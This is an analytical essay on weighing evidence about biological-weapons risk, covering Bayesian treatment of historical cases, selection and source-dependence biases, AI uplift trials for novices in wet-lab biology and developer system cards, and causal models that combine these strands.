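The Norwegian study passes only if one letter, in which the welfare agency stated its motive for the reform, counts as at least five ordinary observations. The Prussian and Latin American studies pass only because the counts include results from their own statistical analyses. Without those results, their figures under uniform weights are 10.1 and 15.0.

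Of the five studies that pass, only the one on Wikipedia would still pass if the search were twice as likely to find favourable evidence. That much bias is plausible, since scholars usually write articles to defend a thesis. The coders also left out 74 of the 149 observations because they disagreed about them, so the treatment of ambiguous evidence may matter as much as the choice of formula.

### What a count leaves out

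The method compares one hypothesis with one rival, and it records which side an observation supports but not how strongly. Suppose a single document favours the hypothesis by 30 dB and three vague remarks each count against it by 3 dB. The weights add up to 21 dB in favour of the hypothesis, but a count of one against three gives a uniform-weights Bayes factor of 6/26, which favours the rival by more than 4 to 1. The researcher can count the document as several ordinary observations, but choosing how many requires judging its strength.

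An explanation can probably be true even when most of the available evidence doesn't support it. After a successful cover-up, for example, most documents would support the official story.

The count is still a useful check on the worked example. All three case observations favour skill over knowledge, which gives Bayes factors of 3.75 and 15, on either side of the judged ratio of 7.5. Two observations favour skill over organisation and Aum favours neither, which gives Bayes factors of 2.3 and 7, around the judged 3.75. By López and colleagues' rule, the case record is too thin to set aside either knowledge or organisation. If evidence of trouble with practical work were twice as easy to find as evidence of missing knowledge, the Bayes factors for skill over knowledge would fall to about 2.1 and 6.8.

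Counting observations can also exaggerate the evidence. In the worked example, the anthrax letters favour skill over knowledge by only 1 dB, but they count as much as the Soviet transfer, which favours skill by 4.8 dB. A fourth observation favouring skill, however weak, would raise the uniform-weights figure from 15 to 31.

Fairfield and Charman would defend judged likelihood ratios. In their 2022 book, they argue that attending to likelihood ratios guards against common forms of confirmation bias. In *A Dialogue with the Data*, their 2018 article on iterative research, they also reject as unnecessary the mechanisms other scholars have suggested for separating exploratory from confirmatory analysis. Asking how well each piece of evidence fits the rival hypotheses protects a researcher from misreading the evidence she has. It is a weaker defence against one-sided search, because she cannot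 apply it to interviews she never sought.

### Accounts that share a source

In the Aum case, one source can look like several. An analyst who separately entered the report by Danzig and colleagues, Bleek's summary of it and every later article based on either would count the same former members' accounts repeatedly.

A simple correction is to estimate the chance, *c*, that a later account only repeats the first one's source. If it does, its agreement with the first was certain under every hypothesis. If it doesn't, the usual likelihood applies. The likelihood of the later account, given the first, is therefore

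*c* + (1 − *c*) × (likelihood of an independent account).

The illustrative likelihoods for Aum are 0.6 under skill and 0.3 under knowledge. If *c* is 0.8, a second account has a likelihood of 0.92 under skill and 0.86 under knowledge, so it adds 0.3 dB instead of 3. Five accounts would add 15 dB in total if they were independent, but with this correction they add about 4 dB.

The worked example counts Aum only once, so it avoids the crudest version of this error, but the cases are still dependent in a subtler way. Ouagrham-Gormley has written about the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum, and uses the idea of hands-on skill throughout that work. If a scholar tends to interpret ordinary mismanagement as a lack of skill, she will probably do so in every case she studies, and the errors will not cancel out.

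### Which cases enter the record

A group that reaches the practical stage has to buy equipment, find premises and perhaps test its product, all of which can attract attention, while one that quarrels and breaks up after a month may leave no trace. The record may therefore contain too many failures of skill and too few of organisation, even if every historian is careful.

The bias factor can represent this. Keep the earlier illustrative shares, with the most important obstacle in general stopping 60% of groups and each of the others 20%, and suppose that a group stopped by a lack of skill is three times as likely to enter the record as any other. Because nobody knows how many groups have tried, the analyst should ask what share of *recorded* failures would be failures of skill. Under the skill hypothesis the share is

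3 × 0.6 / (3 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 82%,

and under the organisation hypothesis it is 3 × 0.2 / (3 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 43%. Learning that a recorded group failed for lack of skill is now worth 2.8 dB, down from 4.8.

The same adjustment makes the less visible kind of case more informative. A recorded failure of organisation has a probability of 43% under the organisation hypothesis and 9% under the skill hypothesis, so it favours organisation by 6.7 dB instead of 4.8 dB. An analyst who suspects that the record under-represents one kind of case should therefore look hardest for cases of that kind.

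Successes are more visible than failures. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, and every success but only a tenth of the failures enter the record, about one recorded case in six will be a success. Taking that as the success rate would overstate it about eightfold. Secret state programmes may bias the record in the other direction. Some may never have been discovered, and if well-run programmes were also better at keeping secrets, the known ones would make the work look harder than it is. That would weaken the Soviet evidence for skill, though nobody can say by how much.

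### When silence is evidence

Missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that somebody would have found the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Suppose investigators search a failed group's files and find no list of unanswered technical questions. For illustration, a group that lacked knowledge would have written such a list with a probability of 0.8, and a group that lacked skill with a probability of 0.2. If the files are nearly complete, so that investigators would find an existing list 90% of the time, the probability of finding nothing is

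1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

under knowledge and 0.82 under skill. The silence favours skill by 4.7 dB. If the group burned most of its papers and investigators would find an existing list only 10% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.92 and 0.98, and the silence is worth 0.3 dB.

The chance that evidence survives depends on what people wanted others to know. Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, advise researchers to work out how people in a case decided whether to leave traces of their actions and motives. If a theory implies that they would have hidden what they did, missing documents do not count against it. This reasoning applies to almost everyone who has worked on biological weapons, but it is easy to abuse. An analyst who attributes a gap to the group's secrecy under one hypothesis has to assume the same secrecy under the others, unless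 there is a reason it would differ.

A biological attack that killed ten people would probably come to light, although doctors might at first mistake it for a natural outbreak. The absence of any known fatal attack since the anthrax letters of 2001 is therefore some evidence of how often such attacks happen. It is much weaker evidence of how often small groups try and give up, because most such efforts might never become known.

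Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte also suggest indirect tests, in which researchers gather evidence outside the case about whether people behave as the theory assumes. For example, if no record shows why a group's practical work failed, researchers can still learn from how often beginners fail at comparable work under observation. Uplift trials can supply some of that evidence.

### The worked example at half weight

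Nobody can measure the correlation between the three case observations or the bias in the search that produced them. As a rough alternative, the analyst can halve every weight in decibels and see what changes. This is the same as taking the square root of each likelihood ratio, so it can be done directly on the three products for the whole case record. The illustrative products of 0.024, 0.18 and 0.048 become 0.155, 0.424 and 0.219. With equal priors, the posteriors are about 19% for knowledge, 53% for skill and 27% for organisation.

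One half is a convention. It amounts to saying that three observations carry as much information as one and a half independent ones. By a rule of thumb from survey sampling, *N* observations with a correlation of τ between each pair are worth about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)τ) independent ones, so half weight corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. That is high for cases as different as a Japanese sect, a Soviet factory and an American scientist. But the discount also has to cover the uneven search and the possibility that the original weights were too generous. (López and colleagues found that this rule of thumb can itself leave the evidence looking too strong, and they use it only as an aid to interpretation.)

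The table compares half weight with a heavier discount and with a version that grants the critics' specific objections. In that version, the likelihoods under knowledge rise to 0.5 for Aum and 0.4 for the state programmes, and those under organisation rise to 0.6 for the state programmes and 0.5 for the letters. All the inputs are illustrative:

| | Knowledge | Skill | Organisation | Skill against knowledge | Skill against organisation |
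|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 9.5% | 71.4% | 19.0% | 8.8 dB | 5.7 dB |
| Half weight | 19.4% | 53.1% | 27.4% | 4.4 dB | 2.9 dB |
| Quarter weight | 26.0% | 43.0% | 30.9% | 2.2 dB | 1.4 dB |
| Critics' likelihoods, full weight | 18.2% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 3.5 dB | 0 dB |

A uniform discount brings the three probabilities closer together but cannot change their order, so skill stays the most probable at any weight above zero and keeps a majority until the weight falls to about 42%. The critics' likelihoods weaken the case for skill more because they remove its entire lead over organisation, most of which came from the letters. Disputing whether a lone attacker counts against the organisation hypothesis is therefore a stronger challenge to that case than arguing that historical evidence is unreliable in general.

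## Reading AI uplift trials as evidence

Nobody in the historical cases had AI help, so they provide no evidence about its effect. The most direct evidence comes from a summer 2025 experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. About half the participants worked with AI systems and the rest worked without them.

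Before the trial, an OpenAI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial tested whether beginners could use that ability to get practical results.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A research nonprofit called Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers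 told them the goal of each task but not how to achieve it. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence, a harmless model of the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers had chosen completion of all three as the main outcome. The table gives the success rates, with those for single tasks taken from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

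| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Core task: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Extra measurement task | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome. It did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 AI users succeeded at this task, compared with 40 of 64 in the other group, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is only modest evidence.

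Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned. For a typical task of this kind, people with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without it (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

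A result in this trial counts as statistically significant if data at least as favourable to AI would occur less than 5% of the time if AI did not help. When few people succeed in either group, a trial will often miss that standard even if AI does help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were much lower, and Hong and colleagues calculated that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

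The trial would therefore have produced a non-significant result 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference. The lack of significance alone favours no uplift over doubled odds by about 1.5 to 1 (1.7 dB), and over tripled odds by about 3.5 to 1 (5.5 dB). A reader who knows only that the trial "found no significant difference" has learned very little about whether AI doubles a novice's odds of success.

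### Likelihoods for different sizes of uplift

The estimates themselves are more informative. Ratios are easiest to handle as natural logarithms, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from no effect. On that scale, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 runs from −0.301 to 0.963. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the standard deviation is

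(0.963 + 0.301) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.3225.

If the centre is 1.4, or 0.336 on the log scale, the likelihood of an uplift ratio *r* is proportional to

exp(−(ln *r* − 0.336)² / (2 × 0.3225²)).

On the natural-log scale, no uplift is 0.336 below the trial's central estimate and a doubling is 0.357 above it. The two fit the result almost equally well, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.07 to 1 in favour of no uplift. A fourfold uplift is 1.05 above the estimate, more than three standard deviations away, so the likelihood ratio in favour of no uplift over a fourfold one is 116 to 1.

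The same comparison is possible using only the nine people who completed the core sequence. Their numbers depend on the success rate without AI, which nobody knows exactly, so the calculation averages over it, treating every rate up to 25% as equally probable beforehand. Positive decibels in the table favour no uplift:

| No uplift compared with | Estimate pooled over five tasks | Core completions alone |
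|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 to 1 (−2.3 dB) | 1.9 to 1 (2.8 dB) |
| 2 times | 1.07 to 1 (0.3 dB) | 3.9 to 1 (6.0 dB) |
| 3 times | 9.5 to 1 (9.8 dB) | 15 to 1 (11.7 dB) |
| 4 times | 116 to 1 (20.6 dB) | 46 to 1 (16.6 dB) |

An analyst has to choose one column, because adding the two would count the same nine people twice. The pooled estimate uses far more data but assumes that the five tasks resemble both one another and the work of concern. The core completions are the outcome the researchers chose in advance, but they depend on very few people. In both columns, the trial provides strong evidence against a fourfold uplift and little evidence for or against a small one.

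The pooled column is approximate because the calculation treats the interval as though it came from the data alone, when it comes from a posterior that already includes the model's prior. Hong and colleagues used weak priors, so the distortion is probably small, but small changes matter in the comparison between no uplift and a doubling. If the centre is 1.42 instead of 1.4, the trial favours a doubling over no uplift by 1.03 to 1, and the ratio favouring no uplift over a fourfold increase falls to 96 to 1. The trial is therefore best read as providing 0 dB of evidence between no uplift and a doubling.

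The 1.42 is also a prediction for a single task outside the trial. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7. The model's direct estimate for the sequence is only 1.32, partly because AI users did worse at assembling DNA. Using that estimate and its interval changes the ratios to 1.6 to 1 against a doubling and about 360 to 1 against a fourfold uplift.

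### Testing a gain of ten percentage points

Policy thresholds for uplift sometimes use percentage points instead of ratios, and a report from the research organisation GovAI uses a threshold of ten. Suppose the success rate without AI is exactly what the trial observed, 5 in 76, or 6.58%. A ten-point gain would raise it to 16.58%. The probability that exactly 4 of 77 AI users succeed is then

no uplift: C(77, 4) × 0.0658⁴ × 0.9342⁷³ = 17.6%

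ten-point gain: C(77, 4) × 0.1658⁴ × 0.8342⁷³ = 0.18%.

The ratio is about 96 to 1 against the gain, or 19.8 dB. (Rounding the control rate to 6.6% gives 97.)

This overstates the evidence, because the control rate is an estimate from five successes. If the true rate were 4% and the internet group did slightly better by chance, a ten-point gain would take AI users only to 14%, and four successes would be less surprising. Averaging over all control rates from 0 to 90% with equal weight reduces the ratio to 44 to 1, or 16.4 dB. By the same method, the result is about 1,000 times as likely under no uplift as under the 15-point gain that the forecasters predicted. METR reports that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat.

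Active Site warns that one or two lucky participants could substantially change the main outcome. With the control rate fixed, each additional success in the AI group would divide the likelihood ratio against a ten-percentage-point gain by 2.8. If six AI users had succeeded rather than four, the ratio would have been 12 to 1 instead of 96 to 1.

The relative size of a ten-point gain also depends on the starting rate. It is a 2.5-fold increase from 6.6% and a 1.2-fold increase from 50%. The trial is strong evidence against a ten-point gain on the core sequence because hardly anyone could complete that sequence. On the much easier task of growing cells, AI users led by 13.6 points. An analyst applying a ten-point threshold to real groups therefore has to say how often those groups would succeed without AI, which the trial cannot determine. Anyone who trusts the pooled estimate more than the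 core completions should be less confident, since the pooled estimate favours no uplift over a 2.5-fold increase by only 3 to 1.

### Why so few participants finished

A natural explanation is that the participants lacked hands-on skill, which AI could not give them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach some techniques better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

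A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the AI models points to a different cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, was published in November 2026 by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND. It examined the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to make choices before any practical work that they could have settled entirely on a computer. The original coding counted 56 of the 77 AI users as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the practical work.

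The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 AI users had tried an approach that could have worked. Success at the practical stage was therefore as high as 12 in 29 (41%), not the 12 in 56 (21%) that the original coding implied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given wrong advice at the earlier stage. People who made the right choices may have been more capable in general, so 41% could be too high for the rest. But 27 of the 44 apparent failures of skill on this task (about 61%) began with a wrong choice on a computer, which a better model could correct without improving anyone's laboratory skills.

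Some participants may also have used the AI models poorly. Forty per cent of AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). If low effort explained the small uplift, heavy users should have done much better. Growing cells was the only task with enough successes to test this, and Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship there between use and success. However, their estimate was imprecise, and heavy users may have asked more questions because they were struggling.

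### Time, motivation and the setting

The sessions totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the researchers forbade study at home. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for about three years, with interruptions. A short trial could overstate or understate AI's value, depending on how AI helps people. If it mainly saves time, the trial overstates its value, because the internet group would eventually catch up. If it gets people past steps they would otherwise never pass, the trial understates its value, because many of those people were still working when time ran out. The earlier successes at growing cells fit the time-saving explanation, and the lead at almost every intermediate step fits either.

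Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. A group that wants to kill people may be far more determined, or may lose interest when its leader does, as Aum's history suggests. Participants also didn't need secrecy or colleagues. The trial supplied the materials and the laboratory, and participants did each task separately instead of combining the results into one project. The AI models ran without the safety filters that members of the public normally encounter. The trial therefore tested whether AI helps an individual with bench work when everything else is in place.

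METR says that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them. The objections to the trial affect different comparisons, so a single discount on the whole result would not capture this uncertainty. Better prompting or more time might turn a 1.4-fold uplift into a doubling, a change the trial could hardly detect anyway. A fourfold uplift would be as probable as no uplift only if the trial's conditions had hidden a much larger effect.

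Average uplift may also be the wrong quantity to measure. If many people try and only the most able come close to succeeding, the risk depends on how much AI helps those few. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped participants with higher reasoning scores or more biology experience any more than it helped the others, but again they could test this only for the task of growing cells. The trial included no trained biologists.

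### Plans and computer tasks

Other studies have measured much larger effects on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on a range of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The exception was a test of long-form virology answers, where the group with AI scored 0.53 and the group without it scored 0.58.

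The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported similarly large gains. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found in 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible experimental protocols for recreating a virus. AISI also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. The first finding compares people with AI to people with only the internet, so it can support a likelihood ratio. The second, as quoted, gives no success rate without AI. In Hong's trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard, so success with AI does not by itself show uplift.

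These results seem to conflict with the laboratory trial. If success requires a feasible plan, and everyone who has one is equally likely to complete the practical work, then a fivefold increase in feasible plans should produce a fivefold increase in finished work. The trial is strong evidence against an effect that large, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for the tasks it used. The internet group had eight weeks to find a workable plan, and may have caught up. People who need AI to plan may be worse at laboratory work than those who don't. Or the plans may look sound to a marker but contain errors that matter in practice, as Rodriguez and colleagues found for one task. Whichever explanation is right, an analyst should not treat a fivefold gain in planning as a fivefold gain in the chance of an attack.

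Earlier planning studies found less uplift. In 2024 RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with AI and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams using one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams using another scored slightly higher. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had AI. The study was a reasonable test of the models of its time, which often refused to answer, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

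OpenAI ran a similar study in 2024 with 50 biologists and 50 students, using a model with fewer safeguards. With AI, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI had helped novices somewhat in writing attack plans, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. These scores are hard to convert into likelihoods for an attack. If every plan would fail, a higher average score may mean that people are closer to a working plan, or only that they make fewer of the mistakes that a marker counts.

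### Developers as sources on their own products

Much of the recent evidence comes from *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks when they release it. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorate-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 without it. None of the plans was fully workable. An earlier card reported a 1.97-fold gain for experts using Claude Opus 4.5. These participants were specialists writing plans, so the results supplement Hong's trial but cannot replace it.

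The developer decides which tests to run, who takes part, how to mark the answers and what to publish. A finding of dangerous uplift can delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so a reassuring result deserves some suspicion. An alarming result is partly an admission against interest, like the Chilean deputy's, and may seem more credible for that reason, but developers also benefit from a reputation for powerful models and for candour about risk.

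The analyst can treat the developer's published statement as the evidence, as with testimony from any witness who has a stake in the outcome. Suppose a developer reports uplift below its danger threshold 95% of the time when uplift really is small and 50% of the time when it is large. A reassuring report then favours small uplift by only 1.9 to 1, or 2.8 dB. An alarming report favours large uplift by 0.5/0.05, or 10 dB. If the developer would exaggerate a small effect 20% of the time, the weight of an alarming report falls to 4 dB. Independent graders and a test plan published in advance would justify higher weights.

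Hong's trial was more independent but still had some ties to the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of its three funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. Because the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance and the assessors did not know who had used AI, a funder would have had little chance to influence the result.

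### What the trial implies about newer models

All the participants used models from mid-2025. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. METR explains that such trials lag behind because they are slow and expensive. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running one about every six months.

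Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and give better answers to badly written questions. That is a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but a novice might still fail to follow the improved answers.

Two benchmarks test AI agents working alone, so they don't measure what a person achieves with AI help. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A company, Gamow Labs, produced the benchmark, and the decisions it tests are probably harder than following an established method. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle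 everyday wet-lab science* describes a set of 100 tasks in reading experimental data. These are more routine, but OpenAI is assessing its own models.

The worked example concerns 2027, so the analyst has to decide how much a mid-2025 result still counts. One way is to suppose that uplift in 2027 equals the uplift in the trial multiplied by an unknown factor. Suppose, for illustration, that this factor is as likely to be above 1 as below it and has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, which gives it a 95% range from about 0.4 to 2.7. The combined standard deviation is

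√(0.3225² + 0.5²) = 0.595,

and the evidence for no uplift over a fourfold uplift falls from 116 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

Even that is generous to a sceptic, because models have improved since 2025. If the factor is centred on 1.5 instead, with the same spread, the trial slightly favours a fourfold uplift in 2027 over none, by 1.2 to 1. The trial's strongest finding, that AI did not help novices enormously, is therefore only weak evidence about the models available in 2027, though it is strong evidence about the models the novices used.

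## Linking cases and trials in one causal model

The historical cases give the probability that each of three obstacles is the main one, and the laboratory trial gives a likelihood for each size of uplift. To connect the two, the analyst must state how much uplift to expect if a given obstacle is the main one. The analyst can write that connection down in a causal model and then update everything that depends on it.

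### Causal types and clues

The 2015 framework of Humphreys and Jacobs starts with a cause and an outcome that are each either present or absent. One of their examples is whether economic crises bring down authoritarian regimes. Every regime belongs to one of four *causal types*:

- It would collapse without a crisis but survive with one.
- It would survive without a crisis but collapse with one.
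- It would survive either way.
- It would collapse either way.

Nobody can observe a regime's type, because each regime either had a crisis or did not. If a regime had a crisis and collapsed, the crisis may have caused the collapse, or the regime may have been about to collapse anyway. To tell these apart, the researcher looks inside the case for a *clue*, such as minutes of a meeting at which generals discussed unpaid wages, and judges how probable the clue is for each type. The model then jointly updates its estimates of how common each type is, how likely each type is to have a crisis, and how often each type leaves the clue. It can combine many cases where only the crisis and the outcome are known with a few that somebody has studied closely.

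The supplement by Humphreys and Jacobs includes a small example of learning across cases. Suppose crises strike half of all regimes at random, and two claims are equally probable beforehand. Under the first, a regime collapses if and only if a crisis strikes it. Under the second, crises make no difference, and half of all regimes collapse. The researcher observes two regimes, one that had a crisis and collapsed and one that had no crisis and survived. The probability of observing this pair is 1/2 under the first claim and 1/8 under the second, so the probability that crises matter rises from 1/2 to 4/5.

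The researcher can add a clue from the collapsed regime to the same calculation. In a separate example, the supplement gives a clue a probability of 0.1 if the outcome would have happened anyway. If the cause produced the outcome, the clue's probability is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. If she looks for such a clue and finds it, the odds rise from 4:1 to 20:1, or 95%. If she doesn't find it, they fall to about 2.2:1, or 69%.

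Finding the clue also changes her estimate of how informative the clue is. The expected probability that a regime brought down by a crisis leaves this clue rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. In a more elaborate example in the supplement, almost all the learning is of this kind. One observation lowers the probability of a theory only from 33% to 32%. But it moves the odds between two views of how informative the clue is, both compatible with the rival theory, from even to more than 2 to 1. An analyst can likewise learn more from an uplift trial about the AI models than about what stops small groups.

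### What causal graphs add

Humphreys and Jacobs (2023), in *Integrated Inferences*, rebuild the framework on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In the closing chapter, *Final Words*, they criticise their own 2015 article and Fairfield and Charman's 2017 article for letting researchers choose their beliefs about a hypothesis separately from their beliefs about how informative the evidence is. Both sets of beliefs concern the same causes, so they constrain each other. For example, anyone who thinks a lack of knowledge stops most groups is committed to some view of what happens when people receive that knowledge.

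A graph can also connect studies that have little in common. The chapter *Mixing Models* simulates three studies of a system in which a treatment and a background condition both affect an outcome, and the condition leaves a trace. The first study varies the treatment and records the outcome and the trace. The second varies the treatment and the condition but doesn't record the trace, and the third records only how the condition affects the trace. In each study alone, the trace gives almost no information about whether the treatment caused the outcome in a particular case. When the model is fitted to all three studies, the probability that it did is 82% or 62%, depending on the trace.

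Another simulation in the chapter combines an experiment with observations of people who choose whether to take a treatment. The treatment raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points for those who would choose it and lowers it by 20 for those who would not. Comparing those who chose it with those who did not suggests a gain of 80 points. The experiment alone gives the true average effect, a gain of 20 points, but cannot show that the effect differs between the two groups. With both sets of data, the model estimates the average effect and the effect in each group to within about two points.

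Combining experimental and observational data would be very useful for assessing biological weapons risk, because experiments assign AI help at random, while real groups decide whether to use it. But the observational data are missing, because nobody can yet compare groups that used AI with groups that did not.

Small amounts of detailed evidence are easier to get. In an online guide to their methods, Humphreys and Jacobs simulate 1,000 cases in which a treatment clearly works but could do so by either of two routes. The outcomes alone leave the routes about equally plausible. Adding information about the intermediate steps in 20 cases is enough to attribute the effect almost entirely to one route. The laboratory notebooks from the uplift trial provided similar evidence for the DNA assembly task.

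The same guide shows why such clues are more informative inside a trial. In its example, a researcher has 2,000 cases in which the treatment works entirely through one intermediate step, but she assumes almost nothing about the causes involved. If she doesn't know how people came to receive the treatment, she learns nothing from seeing the intermediate step in a successful case, and the probability that the treatment caused the success stays at 50%. If she knows the treatment was assigned at random, the probability is 86% when the step is present and 53% when it is absent. Nothing was randomised in the historical cases, so the value of their clues depends on the analyst's judgement, however many cases there are.

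### Regression first, process tracing second

A full causal model is a lot to specify, and Behrens and Rohlfing (2025), in *The Integration of Bayesian Regression Analysis and Bayesian Process Tracing*, propose working in stages. They first use a Bayesian regression to estimate how strongly a cause and an outcome are associated across many cases. The researcher then uses the regression's credible interval and Bayes factor to update their confidence in the mechanisms that might connect the two, and this updated confidence becomes the prior for process tracing. Behrens and Rohlfing also use outcomes simulated from the regression to choose which cases to study closely. They apply the method to colonial development.

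There have been too few biological weapons attacks to run such a regression, but the trial could take its place, and its result would set the prior for the case histories. The order doesn't affect the posterior, so an analyst can start with whichever evidence is easier to judge. The analyst still has to link the two stages by predicting how much AI should help novices if skill is the main obstacle. Without that prediction, a Bayes factor for "AI helps novices" can't be converted into a prior for "skill is the main obstacle".

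### Two roles for one result

An uplift trial is evidence about which obstacle is largest in a world without AI, because help with knowledge should matter most to people who mainly lack knowledge. It is also evidence that AI may be shrinking an obstacle that used to stop real groups, because if novices can now get that help, so can those groups.

In the worked example, the knowledge hypothesis predicts that AI will multiply success in the trial by 3, the skill hypothesis by 1.2 and the organisation hypothesis by 1.5. These predictions are illustrative. AI can explain things, so it should help greatly if novices lack explanations but only a little if they lack practice. The organisation hypothesis predicts an intermediate effect because the laboratory has already supplied the organisation, so AI helps with a mix of the other two obstacles.

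The two roles are easiest to see with a more dramatic result than the real one. Imagine that the trial had been just as precise but had found a threefold uplift. Starting from the case posteriors of 9.5% for knowledge, 71.4% for skill and 19.0% for organisation, this would raise knowledge to 75% and leave skill at 10% and organisation at 15%. If the trial's uplift carries over to real groups, and success without AI is equally likely under each hypothesis, AI multiplies their success by an average of

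0.75 × 3 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.15 × 1.5 = 2.6.

The table compares this with three ways of getting it wrong, using the same illustrative inputs:

| How the analyst uses the result | Probability of the knowledge hypothesis | Factor by which AI raises success |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence about the obstacle only | 75% | 1.0 |
| As a change in the world only | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| In both roles, once each | 75% | 2.6 |
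| In both roles, but entered twice as evidence | 98% | 3.0 |

If an analyst uses the trial result only as evidence about the obstacle, they will conclude that small groups mostly lack knowledge, then estimate the risk as though those groups still had no way to get it. This is the worst of the three errors because stronger evidence from the trial that AI is dangerous leads to a more reassuring conclusion.

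The joint model estimates a 2.6-fold uplift, lower than the threefold uplift observed in the trial. The case record had made such a large uplift surprising, which is a reason to suspect that chance inflated the trial result. An analyst who treats the uplift only as a change in the world would take the threefold figure at face value.

Informed priors can lead to double counting. If the specialist who supplies the prior has already read about the trial, its result can easily enter the model twice, once through the prior and once as evidence. Asking the specialist whether they had already seen the result would catch this.

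An analyst can also make a less obvious error by changing what the hypotheses mean partway through the analysis. The hypotheses rank the obstacles in a world without AI. If the analyst starts to read "the main obstacle" as the main obstacle now that AI is available, the same threefold uplift becomes evidence against the knowledge hypothesis, because AI has just supplied the knowledge. Either definition could work, but the probabilities from the historical cases apply only to the one that assumes no AI.

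### The combined posterior

The real trial's pooled estimate was an uplift of about 1.4. Relative to an uplift of exactly 1.4, its likelihood is 0.89 under the skill hypothesis's prediction of 1.2 and 0.98 under the organisation hypothesis's prediction of 1.5. Multiplying the case posteriors by these likelihoods, and by the likelihood under the knowledge hypothesis, then dividing by the sum, gives the combined posterior. The table shows it for three illustrative versions of the knowledge hypothesis, calculated from unrounded likelihoods:

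| | Likelihood under knowledge | Knowledge | Skill | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases alone | | 9.5% | 71.4% | 19.0% |
| Knowledge predicts 3 | 0.06 | 0.7% | 76.8% | 22.5% |
| Knowledge predicts 2 | 0.54 | 5.9% | 72.8% | 21.3% |
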